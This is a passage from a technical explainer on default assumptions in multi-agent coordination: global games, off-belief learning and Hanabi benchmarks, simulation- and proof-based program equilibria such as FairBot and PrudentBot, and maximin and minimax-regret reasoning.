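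The player whose reading is exactly at the boundary holds the uniform belief. This player needs to know what share of the others have higher readings, because those players will invest. If every value of θ was equally likely to begin with, the player's own reading does not indicate whether it is higher or lower than the others'. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the share with higher readings is below z when θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Given x, the probability of this is exactly z. Every share is therefore equally likely, the expected share is 1/2, and investing is worth x − 1/2.

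A player can reach the same decision without any of this reasoning by estimating θ, assuming that every turnout is equally likely, and choosing the best action. The assumption is wrong for most players, but it still leads them to the right choice. A player with a very high reading, for example, should expect almost everyone to invest, but would also invest if they expected only half the others to.

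This shortcut requires two actions, and joining must become more attractive as more people join. Some conditions must also be good enough, and some bad enough, to settle the choice whatever other people do. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that public signals such as market prices can break the result by helping people coordinate, which brings back multiple equilibria. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* finds that the result doesn't depend on the particular kind of noise in the original models. It is enough that players can't perfectly distinguish almost identical conditions.

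Players' choices also depend on whether they know how unreliable their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that when players know their information is poor, more of them choose the best response to a uniform belief about the others. When they are unsure of its quality, more of them choose an action that guarantees the same payoff whatever happens.

The shortcut predicts what players will do, which is not always what is best for them. If θ is 0.3, everyone would earn 0.3 by investing together, but players with accurate readings stay out and earn nothing. The uniform default likewise leads both hunters in the stag hunt to choose hare.

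### Why a random partner is a poor model of a teammate

The uniform default causes a more basic problem in teamwork: the agent has no reason to help, because a partner who acts at random will ignore its help. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small signalling game.

A pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice can see which it is, but Bob can't. Alice can end the game for a reward of 1, send a signal with a light, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Removing the barrier subtracts 5 from the reward, and sending the signal subtracts nothing. If the game continues, Bob can guess which pet it is, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

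If Bob acts at random, he guesses cat, guesses dog or declines to guess with equal probability, and the average value is 0.17 whatever Alice does. The table shows how the value of Alice's choices depends on what she assumes about Bob.

| What Alice assumes about Bob | Use the light | End the game | Remove the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| He acts at random | 0.17 | 1 | −4.83 |
| He reads the light as she does | 10 | 1 | 5 |
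| He reads the light the opposite way | −10 | 1 | 5 |
| He reads nothing into the light, but uses what he sees | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

If Alice assumes that Bob acts at random, she ends the game for a reward of 1. If she was trained by self-play, she uses the light, because she and her training partner have learned a code. Whether "on" means cat or dog varies between training runs. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. With a stranger who will guess, using the light is better for Alice than removing the barrier only if there is more than a 75 percent chance that the stranger uses her code.

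More steps of reasoning could in principle solve the problem. A level-1 Bob, who thinks Alice acts at random, learns nothing from the light but names the pet correctly if he can see it. A level-2 Alice expects this and removes the barrier. In a cognitive hierarchy, however, Alice also considers that Bob may act at random, and she ends the game if she thinks the chance of that is above about 41 percent. The cognitive hierarchy agents that Hu and colleagues trained never found the safe solution of removing the barrier. They ended the game at level 1 and used arbitrary light codes at higher levels.

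### Off-belief learning

In this game, a level-1 agent assumes that its partner acts at random, both when it interprets what the partner has done and when it predicts what the partner will do next. The assumption is reasonable for interpreting past actions, because Bob shouldn't read anything into the light if he and Alice have not agreed on a code. It is a bad way to predict future actions, because Bob will use what he sees. Off-belief learning keeps the random assumption only for past actions. For future actions, the agent assumes that everyone will play well, using the same policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that it is learning.

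Bob therefore treats the light as meaningless and declines to guess if that is all he sees. If he sees the pet, he names it. Alice knows this, so she compares payoffs of 0.5 for the light, 1 for ending the game and 5 for removing the barrier, and she removes the barrier. In the experiments, off-belief agents earned 5 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

To state the method exactly, let h be everything an agent has seen and done so far, and let π₀ be the default policy. The agent first works out B₀(s | h), the probability that the true situation is s if everyone has followed π₀ up to now. It then values each action a by

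Q(a | h) = Σ B₀(s | h) × [immediate reward for a in s + expected later reward if everyone follows π₁],

where the sum is over all possible situations. The new policy π₁ favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | h) = e^(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ e^(Q(a′ | h)/T),

where the sum in the denominator is over all available actions a′. The number T controls how random the choice is, like the noise parameter μ in noisy introspection. As T approaches 0, the agent almost always takes the best action.

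Hu and colleagues proved that for any T above 0 and any default policy π₀, there is exactly one π₁. Their proof works backwards from the end of the game. The values on the last move depend only on the rewards and on the beliefs that π₀ determines, so the policy for that move is fixed. The values on the move before it depend only on those beliefs and on the last move's policy, so they are fixed too, and so on back to the start. Two developers who use the same default and the same T should therefore end up with the same policy without communicating. Self-play gives no such guarantee, because how an agent interprets a signal and how its partner uses it depend on each other.

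The method also largely avoids the problem of how to list the actions. When Bob sees the light on, he uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely a cat and a dog are, weighting each by the probability that a random Alice would have turned on the light. That probability might be 1/4 or, with a longer list of actions, 1/5, but it is the same for a cat and a dog, so it cancels out. Hu and colleagues proved that any default that ignores private information leads, as T approaches 0, to an optimal grounded policy. A grounded policy uses only what observations literally show and reads no hidden message into others' actions. Alice can still choose actions that reveal useful facts, as she does when she removes the barrier.

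A grounded policy can miss useful clues. For example, if a skilled partner avoids a move that looks good, the partner has probably seen something wrong with it. Repeating off-belief learning with the level-1 policy as the new default can recover some of these clues. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 agent, a level-3 agent as those of a level-2 agent, and so on. At every level, the agent still assumes that future play will be good, whereas an ordinary level-k agent expects its partner to keep playing one level below it. Each repetition produces a policy that does at least as well as the previous one, apart from a possible loss of at most (number of moves) × T/e, which disappears as T approaches 0.

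The uniqueness theorem applies only when agents take turns. If two players move at the same time, neither move comes last, so the proof, which works backward from the last move, cannot start. Suppose both players get 1 for choosing the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. Neither has any earlier moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either action. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order while hiding the earlier one from the player who moves later. The later player assumes the hidden move was random, which makes the policy unique again, although the order can affect the result.

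A unique policy can still perform poorly. In the two-action game, both actions look equally good to the later player, who chooses at random. The earlier player expects this and does the same, so they match half the time. In the lever game, the later player assumes that the earlier one pulled a random lever and picks one of the nine worth 1. The pair earns 0.11, the same as two level-1 agents, whereas Other-Play would earn 0.9. The later player here has to predict a move instead of interpreting one, so the probabilities no longer cancel out and the original objections to the uniform default apply again.

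### Results in Hanabi

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly scores a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. In most of the experiments, a team that makes three wrong plays scores 0.

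Self-play agents play Hanabi very well with their own training partners but often play badly with anyone else. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested a leading self-play method that averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and also training the agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.07. They also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent, where they averaged 15.75, and one with a self-play agent, where they averaged 9.15. In the games with people, teams kept their points after three wrong plays.

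The same researchers also tried level-k training, starting from a random agent, and it did badly. Over ten levels, the cross-play score never exceeded 6.87, and it tended to rise at one level and fall at the next.

Off-belief learning did much better in 2021. To use it in a game as large as Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's own cards, assuming its partner had played at random. At each step of training, they drew a possible hand from this network, simulated the next few moves with the current policy and used the result to improve the policy. Level 1 scored 20.85 in cross-play, almost the same as its 20.92 in self-play. It used no conventions, and in more than 60 percent of its plays it could identify both the colour and the number of the card. Level 4 reached 23.76 in cross-play.

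The table compares these results with those of Cui and colleagues' level-k training. The last column gives scores for play with a bot trained to imitate people's moves in games from an online board game site.

| Method | Cross-play | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play, as retrained in 2021 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
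| Level-k, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Level-k, all levels at once, plus an added best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The level-k scores are for level 5. A level-1 agent in the same experiments scored only about 4, because it had learned to play with a random partner that ignored its hints. Off-belief learning starts from the same random default, but its level-1 agent learns to give useful hints because it is trained on the assumption that its partner will act on them.

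Cui and colleagues improved level-k training mainly by changing its schedule. In sequential training, they trained each level for 24 hours, then froze it and trained the next level to respond to it. The higher-level agent learned the quirks of one partner. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost 0.4 percent of games through too many wrong plays with its training partner and about 20 percent with the others.

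In synchronous training, all the levels learn in parallel, each responding to the latest version of the level below. Every level begins by acting almost at random and becomes more predictable as it learns. The agent above it therefore trains with partners ranging from nearly random to skilled, and encounters a wider range of situations. It also learns to rely less on hidden messages, because a signal's meaning may change during training. Level-5 agents trained this way scored 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs and lost only 0.6 percent of games through wrong plays.

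To check this explanation, Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden cards from the play of level-1 agents. The prediction error was 1.58 when the network was given only the finished agent's play and 1.70 when it was given play from versions throughout training. The changing agent's actions revealed less about the cards, so synchronous training keeps some of the default's randomness at every level, not just the lowest.

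They then added one more agent, which learned a best response to all the levels at once, with most of the weight on the top two. This raised the cross-play score to 23.29. A full cognitive hierarchy reached only 21.42, probably because too many of its training partners were weak.

Cui and colleagues described their score of 16.59 with the human-imitating bot as the best so far. They listed level-4 off-belief learning at 16.00, but the original paper on that method reports 16.76, which would put it slightly ahead. The two methods score close to each other either way, and level-k training has the practical advantage of not needing a simulator that can start from imagined hands.

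### Research from 2025 and 2026

Four more recent papers test these ideas further. The computer scientist Jakob Foerster is an author of all four and also helped develop Other-Play and off-belief learning, so the papers are not an independent check.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built more realistic stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained a network to imitate moves from 101,096 two-player games, then improved it through self-play while keeping it close to the human style. Level-4 off-belief learning, which used no human games, averaged 21.04 with these bots, the best result among the methods they compared under the challenge's limits on human data. The random default therefore did better than an agent trained to respond to a model of a small sample of human games, which scored 19.41. It did worse than the same approach with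 the full set of games, which scored 22.59.

A much simpler method can match off-belief learning when agents play with others trained the same way. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that ordinary self-play often produces compatible agents if training strongly rewards them for keeping their choices random. After training, the agents always take their preferred action. The paper identifies games in which this method doesn't lead to the best symmetry-equivariant policy.

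*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with strategies that language models wrote as code. The models could test and revise their code for up to two hours but never saw the code from other runs. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi with three kinds of partner: agents from separate runs, the bots that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on human games, and a bot that follows a set of conventions used by human players.

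| Method | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot using human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with strongly rewarded randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's code, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's code, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code, conventions given | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

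A high cross-play score is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with other kinds of partners. Rewarding randomness gave the best score when agents from separate runs played together, but a much lower score with the human-like bots. Off-belief learning did well with those bots and very badly with the bot that follows fixed conventions, even though the human players in the training games used the same family of conventions. This is possibly because the human-like bots take the whole history of the game into account, so they can adjust when a partner's moves don't fit the conventions.

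In two other cooperative games, Chirra and colleagues found that the language models' code had the highest cross-play scores in every version they tested. In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's code scored 7.3 in cross-play, against 4.8 for Other-Play and 2.8 for level-4 off-belief learning. The models may have benefited from learning about such games in training, while the other methods started without that knowledge.

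Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found poor coordination in a range of mostly older models, both when the models chose each move directly and when they wrote code in a single attempt. In the cat-or-dog game, models that chose their own moves scored well below 5 in cross-play with one another, though they could have guaranteed 5 by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. With a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the barrier.

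The same caution can be a disadvantage when partners have time to develop a convention. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would discard any convention that arose during play, because it treats the partner's past actions as random. If Alice had turned on the light only for a cat in ten rounds, a level-1 Bob would still infer nothing from the light in the eleventh.

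## Assuming the others will cooperate

A uniform default gives an agent little reason to help a partner. A cooperative default can give it one, but "cooperative" has at least three meanings. These meanings diverge in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

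| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

### Compliance, joint outcomes and matching choices

In the compliant version of the default, the agent assumes that the other will go along with whatever the agent does. This is a sound assumption about something with no strategy, such as a seller's program that accepts any price above cost. But expecting cooperation is not enough to make an agent cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a compliant player cooperates even if the agent defects, so the agent's best response is to defect and get 5. If two agents each expect the other to comply, both will defect and get 1 each.

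In the joint-outcome version of this assumption, the other agent does its part in whatever outcome is best for the two together. Both sides can often work out that outcome from the payoffs without communicating. The assumption is safest where neither side gains by backing out, as in the stag hunt. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a trust game where player 2 does gain by backing out. Player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who receives 6. Player 2 can then keep all 6 or return 4. If player 2 returns 4 and keeps 2, both are better off than if player 1 had kept the money, so a player 1 with the joint-outcome default sends it. A player 2 that cares only about its own payoff keeps the 6, leaving player 1 with nothing.

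In the same-choice version, the agent assumes that the other will make the same choice it does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and cites a later statement of it by J. V. Howard. Two fully rational players in the same position should reach the same answer, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought it enough for the players to know that they have similar abilities, a claim that Barasz and colleagues describe as controversial.

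The similarity does not have to be perfect. If the other makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is therefore better when r is above five-sevenths, about 71 percent. Whether an agent should calculate this way is disputed, because its choice does not cause the other's, and defecting yields more whatever the other has chosen.

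The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. He compared a player who cannot do so to a bridge expert who usually loses and complains that the opponents played incorrectly. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, said that it is hard to judge how similar two people are, but that copies of one computer program are quite normal.

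Players in different positions can reason identically and still make choices that don't match. In the pump sale, a buyer that expects the seller to name the same price expects to gain 40 at a price of 70 and 30 at a price of 80, so it bids 70. A seller with the same assumption expects to gain 10 at 70 and 20 at 80, so it asks for 80 and no sale takes place.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee had already found the simplest cooperative program in the 1980s. This program cooperates if the other program's code is identical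 to its own and defects otherwise.

If two players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others punished it.

The program now checks the same-choice assumption, but the check is so strict that one extra space in the code turns cooperation into defection. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

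A more flexible program would run the other player's program and copy its answer. But if both players submit a program like this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever acts unless there is a point at which they stop simulating each other.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that takes two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
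2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its input, and do what it does.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma above. A cooperates at once 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it runs B, which cooperates at once 5 percent of the time and otherwise runs A again. Sooner or later one of the simulated programs stops at step 1 and cooperates. The program that ran it then makes the same move, as does each program above that, up to the original A. A and B therefore always cooperate and earn 3 each.

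If "defect" replaces "cooperate" in step 1, the chain of simulations is just as long but ends in defection, and the copying carries defection back to the top, so both programs always defect and earn 1. The stopping action serves as the default assumption about the other player, and it determines the result at every depth.

If A stops with cooperation and B stops with defection, the outcome depends on which one stops first. A cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε), about 51 percent, and B about 49 percent. Because they run separate simulations, their moves often don't match. A's average payoff is 2.19 and B's is 2.31, so both do worse than if they had both stopped with cooperation.

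### How large ε can be

Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates only when it stops at step 1. It earns 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, while the defector earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20. FairBot could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting, and no opponent can reduce its payoff below 0.95, so its exploitability is 0.05. The defector earns more than FairBot, but much less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

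In general, a constant defector earns 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3 as long as ε is below 1/2. An opponent could also defect only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability p, FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

This equals 3 when p is 1. Full cooperation is the best response only if the payoff does not fall as p approaches 1. That requires 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε) ≥ 0, so ε can be at most 1/3. When ε is 0.4, for example, always defecting earns only 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser bound of 2/3 for a dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

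A smaller ε protects FairBot better but makes it run longer. Let N be the expected number of simulations FairBot sets off when it plays a copy of itself. With probability 1 − ε it starts one, and the simulated program is in the same position as the original, so N = (1 − ε)(1 + N). This gives N = (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε is 0.05.

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | FairBot's payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
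|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

Filan thought the repeated simulation was wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. He suggested analysing the two programs before running them. A good compiler could detect that the chain has to end in cooperation and skip the simulations.

### The link to tit for tat

Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Step 1 of FairBot corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy, and step 2 to the later rounds. But FairBot's earlier rounds are only simulated, so it can reward cooperation in a game played only once.

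The same construction works for other two-player games. It turns any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program, and Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how exploitable it is. The construction doesn't work for strategies with longer memories, such as "grim trigger", which defects forever once the other player has defected and so has to check every earlier round. A program that did this by running several simulations, each of which ran several more, might never finish.

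### Three or more players

The same problem arises with two opponents. If every program simulates both of the others unless it stops at step 1, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 0.05, the expected number of simulations is 1.9 at the first level, 3.61 at the second and 6.86 at the third. Let h be the probability that a program ever finishes. It finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 percent, so the program runs forever about 95 percent of the time.

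Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 for itself. A player gains 1 by defecting, but with ε at 0.05, its defection also makes each of the others defect about 90 percent as often as it does, which lowers its own payoff by about 1.8. Punishment works here because defecting hurts everyone, so a program can punish without identifying who started it. In other games, the punishment has to target the player who defected first. If a program simulates one player and that player defects, the simulation doesn't show whether that player started it or was punishing the third.

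Cooper and colleagues' solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every player, itself included, and passes each simulation the same sequence with some of the opening numbers removed.

Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. The count is 2, so the program simulates every player once on the sequence starting at 0.31, where the count is 1, and once on the sequence starting at 0.02, where they act immediately. All the simulations have the same stopping number, so none can run past it. Many are duplicates, and a program that stores its results needs only one per player for each step. For three players and an ε of 0.05, that is 57 simulations on average.

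Each program now has a full history of simulated rounds and can use any repeated-game strategy, including grim trigger. Cooper and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. The players must agree on a source of random numbers and on ε. Oesterheld told Filan that the programs still finish if their values of ε differ slightly, though their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

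Without shared random numbers, some cooperation is impossible. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

Suppose pirate 1 uses a private random number to defect three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two independently notices at most three-quarters of the time, so they both hire lawyers only nine-sixteenths of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than it would by cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, because it has first claim on the loot.

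Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that can only simulate one another cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness, unless the programs rely on the threat of never finishing. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare code, can keep all three cooperating without shared randomness. Simulation is also enough in games where each player's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff, because the punishments add up and the punishers don't have to act at the same time.

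### Proof instead of simulation

An earlier program by Barasz and colleagues, also called FairBot, looks for a proof instead of running its opponent. It cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two of these programs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. By the theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate itself, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional, so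 it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate. The result still holds if the programs check only proofs up to some fixed length, provided the limit is large enough.

A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds more trusting. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to show that this program cooperates with the FairBot that searches for proofs, while FairBot defects. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so swapping the labels turns every proof about one into a proof about the other. They must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

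By the same symmetry, two copies of the trusting program defect against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. Two copies of the simulating FairBot do whatever the program does when it acts without simulating its opponent. Two copies of a proof-based program instead take the action each tries to prove the other will take, even though the program falls back on the opposite action when its search fails.

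The two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved in 2022. The simulating program copies its opponent's action, so it cooperates if the proof-based one does, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. Two designers can therefore choose different methods without consulting each other. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with neither FairBot. Simulation is more practical when the opponent is a large neural network, since proving anything about its output may be impossible.

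### Partners that cooperate with everyone

Both FairBots cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so they get 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault and illustrate it with a cold. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could in principle mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

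Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with the proof-based FairBot and with copies of itself. The simulating FairBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with a constant defector 5 percent of the time. Oesterheld relaxed that condition to require only that the opponent defect with at least some chosen probability. PrudentBot and the simulating FairBot then cooperate with each other if that probability is no higher than 1 − ε, or 95 percent here.

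Oesterheld told Filan that whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator depends on who wrote it. In a casual tournament, the program is probably a mistake by someone who spent ten minutes on the problem, so defecting against it is the better choice. A careful designer, however, might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. An agent that would exploit the first program will face defection from the second. A tit-for-tat player in a long repeated game could defect once in round 20 to see whether the other player reacts, but a program in a one-shot game has no spare round for such a test.

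Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine strategies written in plain language. A language model read each pair and decided whether the player in control would split a sum equally or take all of it. The strategy that always shared finished eighth. It was the only one that shared with the strategy that always took, which finished last.

Glass also points out that unconditional sharers do as well as conditional ones when there are no takers, so nothing stops them from spreading, and each one makes taking more profitable. One of the nine strategies dealt with this by taking from anyone who shared with takers. Another took from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer, and when these two strategies met, they took from each other.

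### What the programs need to know about each other

Cooperation through simulation requires running the other program on something it cannot tell apart from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the program game has only the outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A fixed set of test questions, for example, is not enough, because a program could cooperate on those questions and defect everywhere else.

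In the trust game, only player 1 needs to be able to run the other player's program. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns 4 dollars, and player 1's program can run it before deciding whether to send the money. A single run isn't enough, because player 2 could keep everything a quarter of the time and average 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 it gets by always returning the money. Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run the program twice and send the money only if it is returned both times, which lowers that average to 1.69. Player 2's program doesn't run any other program, so the simulations end on their own and player 1 needs no default.

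Reading arbitrary code is much harder than running it. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers played at random without using it. Plain-language strategies are easier to interpret, but they can leave the outcome open. One of Glass's strategies was to share if and only if the other would share with it. When two copies of it meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text. The language model that read them resolved this in favor of sharing, so the cooperative default came from the model, not the strategies.

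## Assuming the worst of the others

Anyone can take advantage of an agent that always cooperates. An agent with a worst-case default avoids this by assuming the other agent will do whatever hurts it most and choosing the action that leaves it best off in that case. How much it gives up for this protection depends on how badly the other agent is likely to behave.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Each of an agent's strategies has a lowest expected payoff, which is what the agent gets if the other does its worst. The maximin strategy is the one whose lowest payoff is highest, and that payoff is the agent's security value:

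security value = max over s of (min over a of u(s, a)),

where s is a strategy of the agent, possibly a random mixture of actions, a is an action of the other agent, and u is the agent's expected payoff. For the buyer of the pump, the maximin strategy is to bid 80 and the security value is 30. This value is the baseline for exploitability.

A second cautious rule is minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent got and what it could have got if it had known the other's action. Under this rule, the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The two rules lead to different choices when the buyer can either make a single offer of 70 or go to another supplier for a certain gain of 15.

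| | Gain if the seller would accept | Gain if the seller would refuse | Lowest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer 70** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Go elsewhere** | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

A maximin buyer goes elsewhere, but a buyer that minimises regret makes the offer, because a refusal would cost it 15 and a missed bargain 25.

Neither rule uses probabilities, so listing two kinds of refusal instead of one changes nothing, whereas it changed the buyer's choice under a uniform default. But minimax regret depends on the buyer's own options. Suppose the buyer has a third option, which gains it 45 if the seller would refuse the offer and nothing if the seller would accept. The largest regrets are now 45 for the offer, 30 for going elsewhere and 40 for the new option. Adding an option that the buyer doesn't take has therefore made it go elsewhere instead of making the offer.

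### Why the guarantee is exact in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so an opponent that pursues its own interest does what the worst-case default predicts. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee itself is also the least that the other can hold it to. This amount is called the value of the game. A maximin player gets at least the value, and no player can expect more against an opponent that plays perfectly.

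In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is 0. A player who chooses each action a third of the time averages 0 whatever the opponent does.

Multiple equilibria also cause no trouble in these games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, point out that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs, and the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without harm. The buyer and seller of the pump can't safely do this, since a bid of 70 from one equilibrium and an ask of 80 from the other produce no sale.

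The maximin player gives up possible winnings against a weak opponent to keep its guarantee. Against someone who always plays rock, uniform play averages 0, while paper would win every round. Maximin reasoning is also more pessimistic with three or more players, because the worst case is that all the others work together against the agent.

### Opponents that would hurt themselves

When players' interests overlap, an opponent may have to hurt itself to do an agent the most harm. For example, a hunter who abandons the stag to spite a partner gets only a hare. An agent that guards against such behaviour may lose more through its own caution than it would have lost to the other agent.

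How much an agent loses by assuming the worst depends on which actions it considers possible for the others. Suppose the seller of the pump can ask 70, ask 80 or refuse to sell at any price.

| What the buyer guards against | Lowest expected gain from bidding 70 | Lowest expected gain from bidding 80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, including refusal | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Any rational action | 0 | 30 | 80 |
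| An ask of 80 up to 10 percent of the time, from a seller that otherwise asks 70 | 36 | 34.5 | 70 |

If the buyer guards against everything, including a refusal to sell, it has no reason to prefer either bid and would give up the negotiation for any certain gain, however small. The buyer can do better if it knows the seller's payoffs. Refusing to sell earns the seller nothing, while asking 70 earns it at least 10 whatever the buyer bids, so a rational seller would not refuse. With refusal excluded, bidding 80 guarantees the buyer 30. If the buyer has a good model of the seller, it can guard only against small departures from that model and bid 70.

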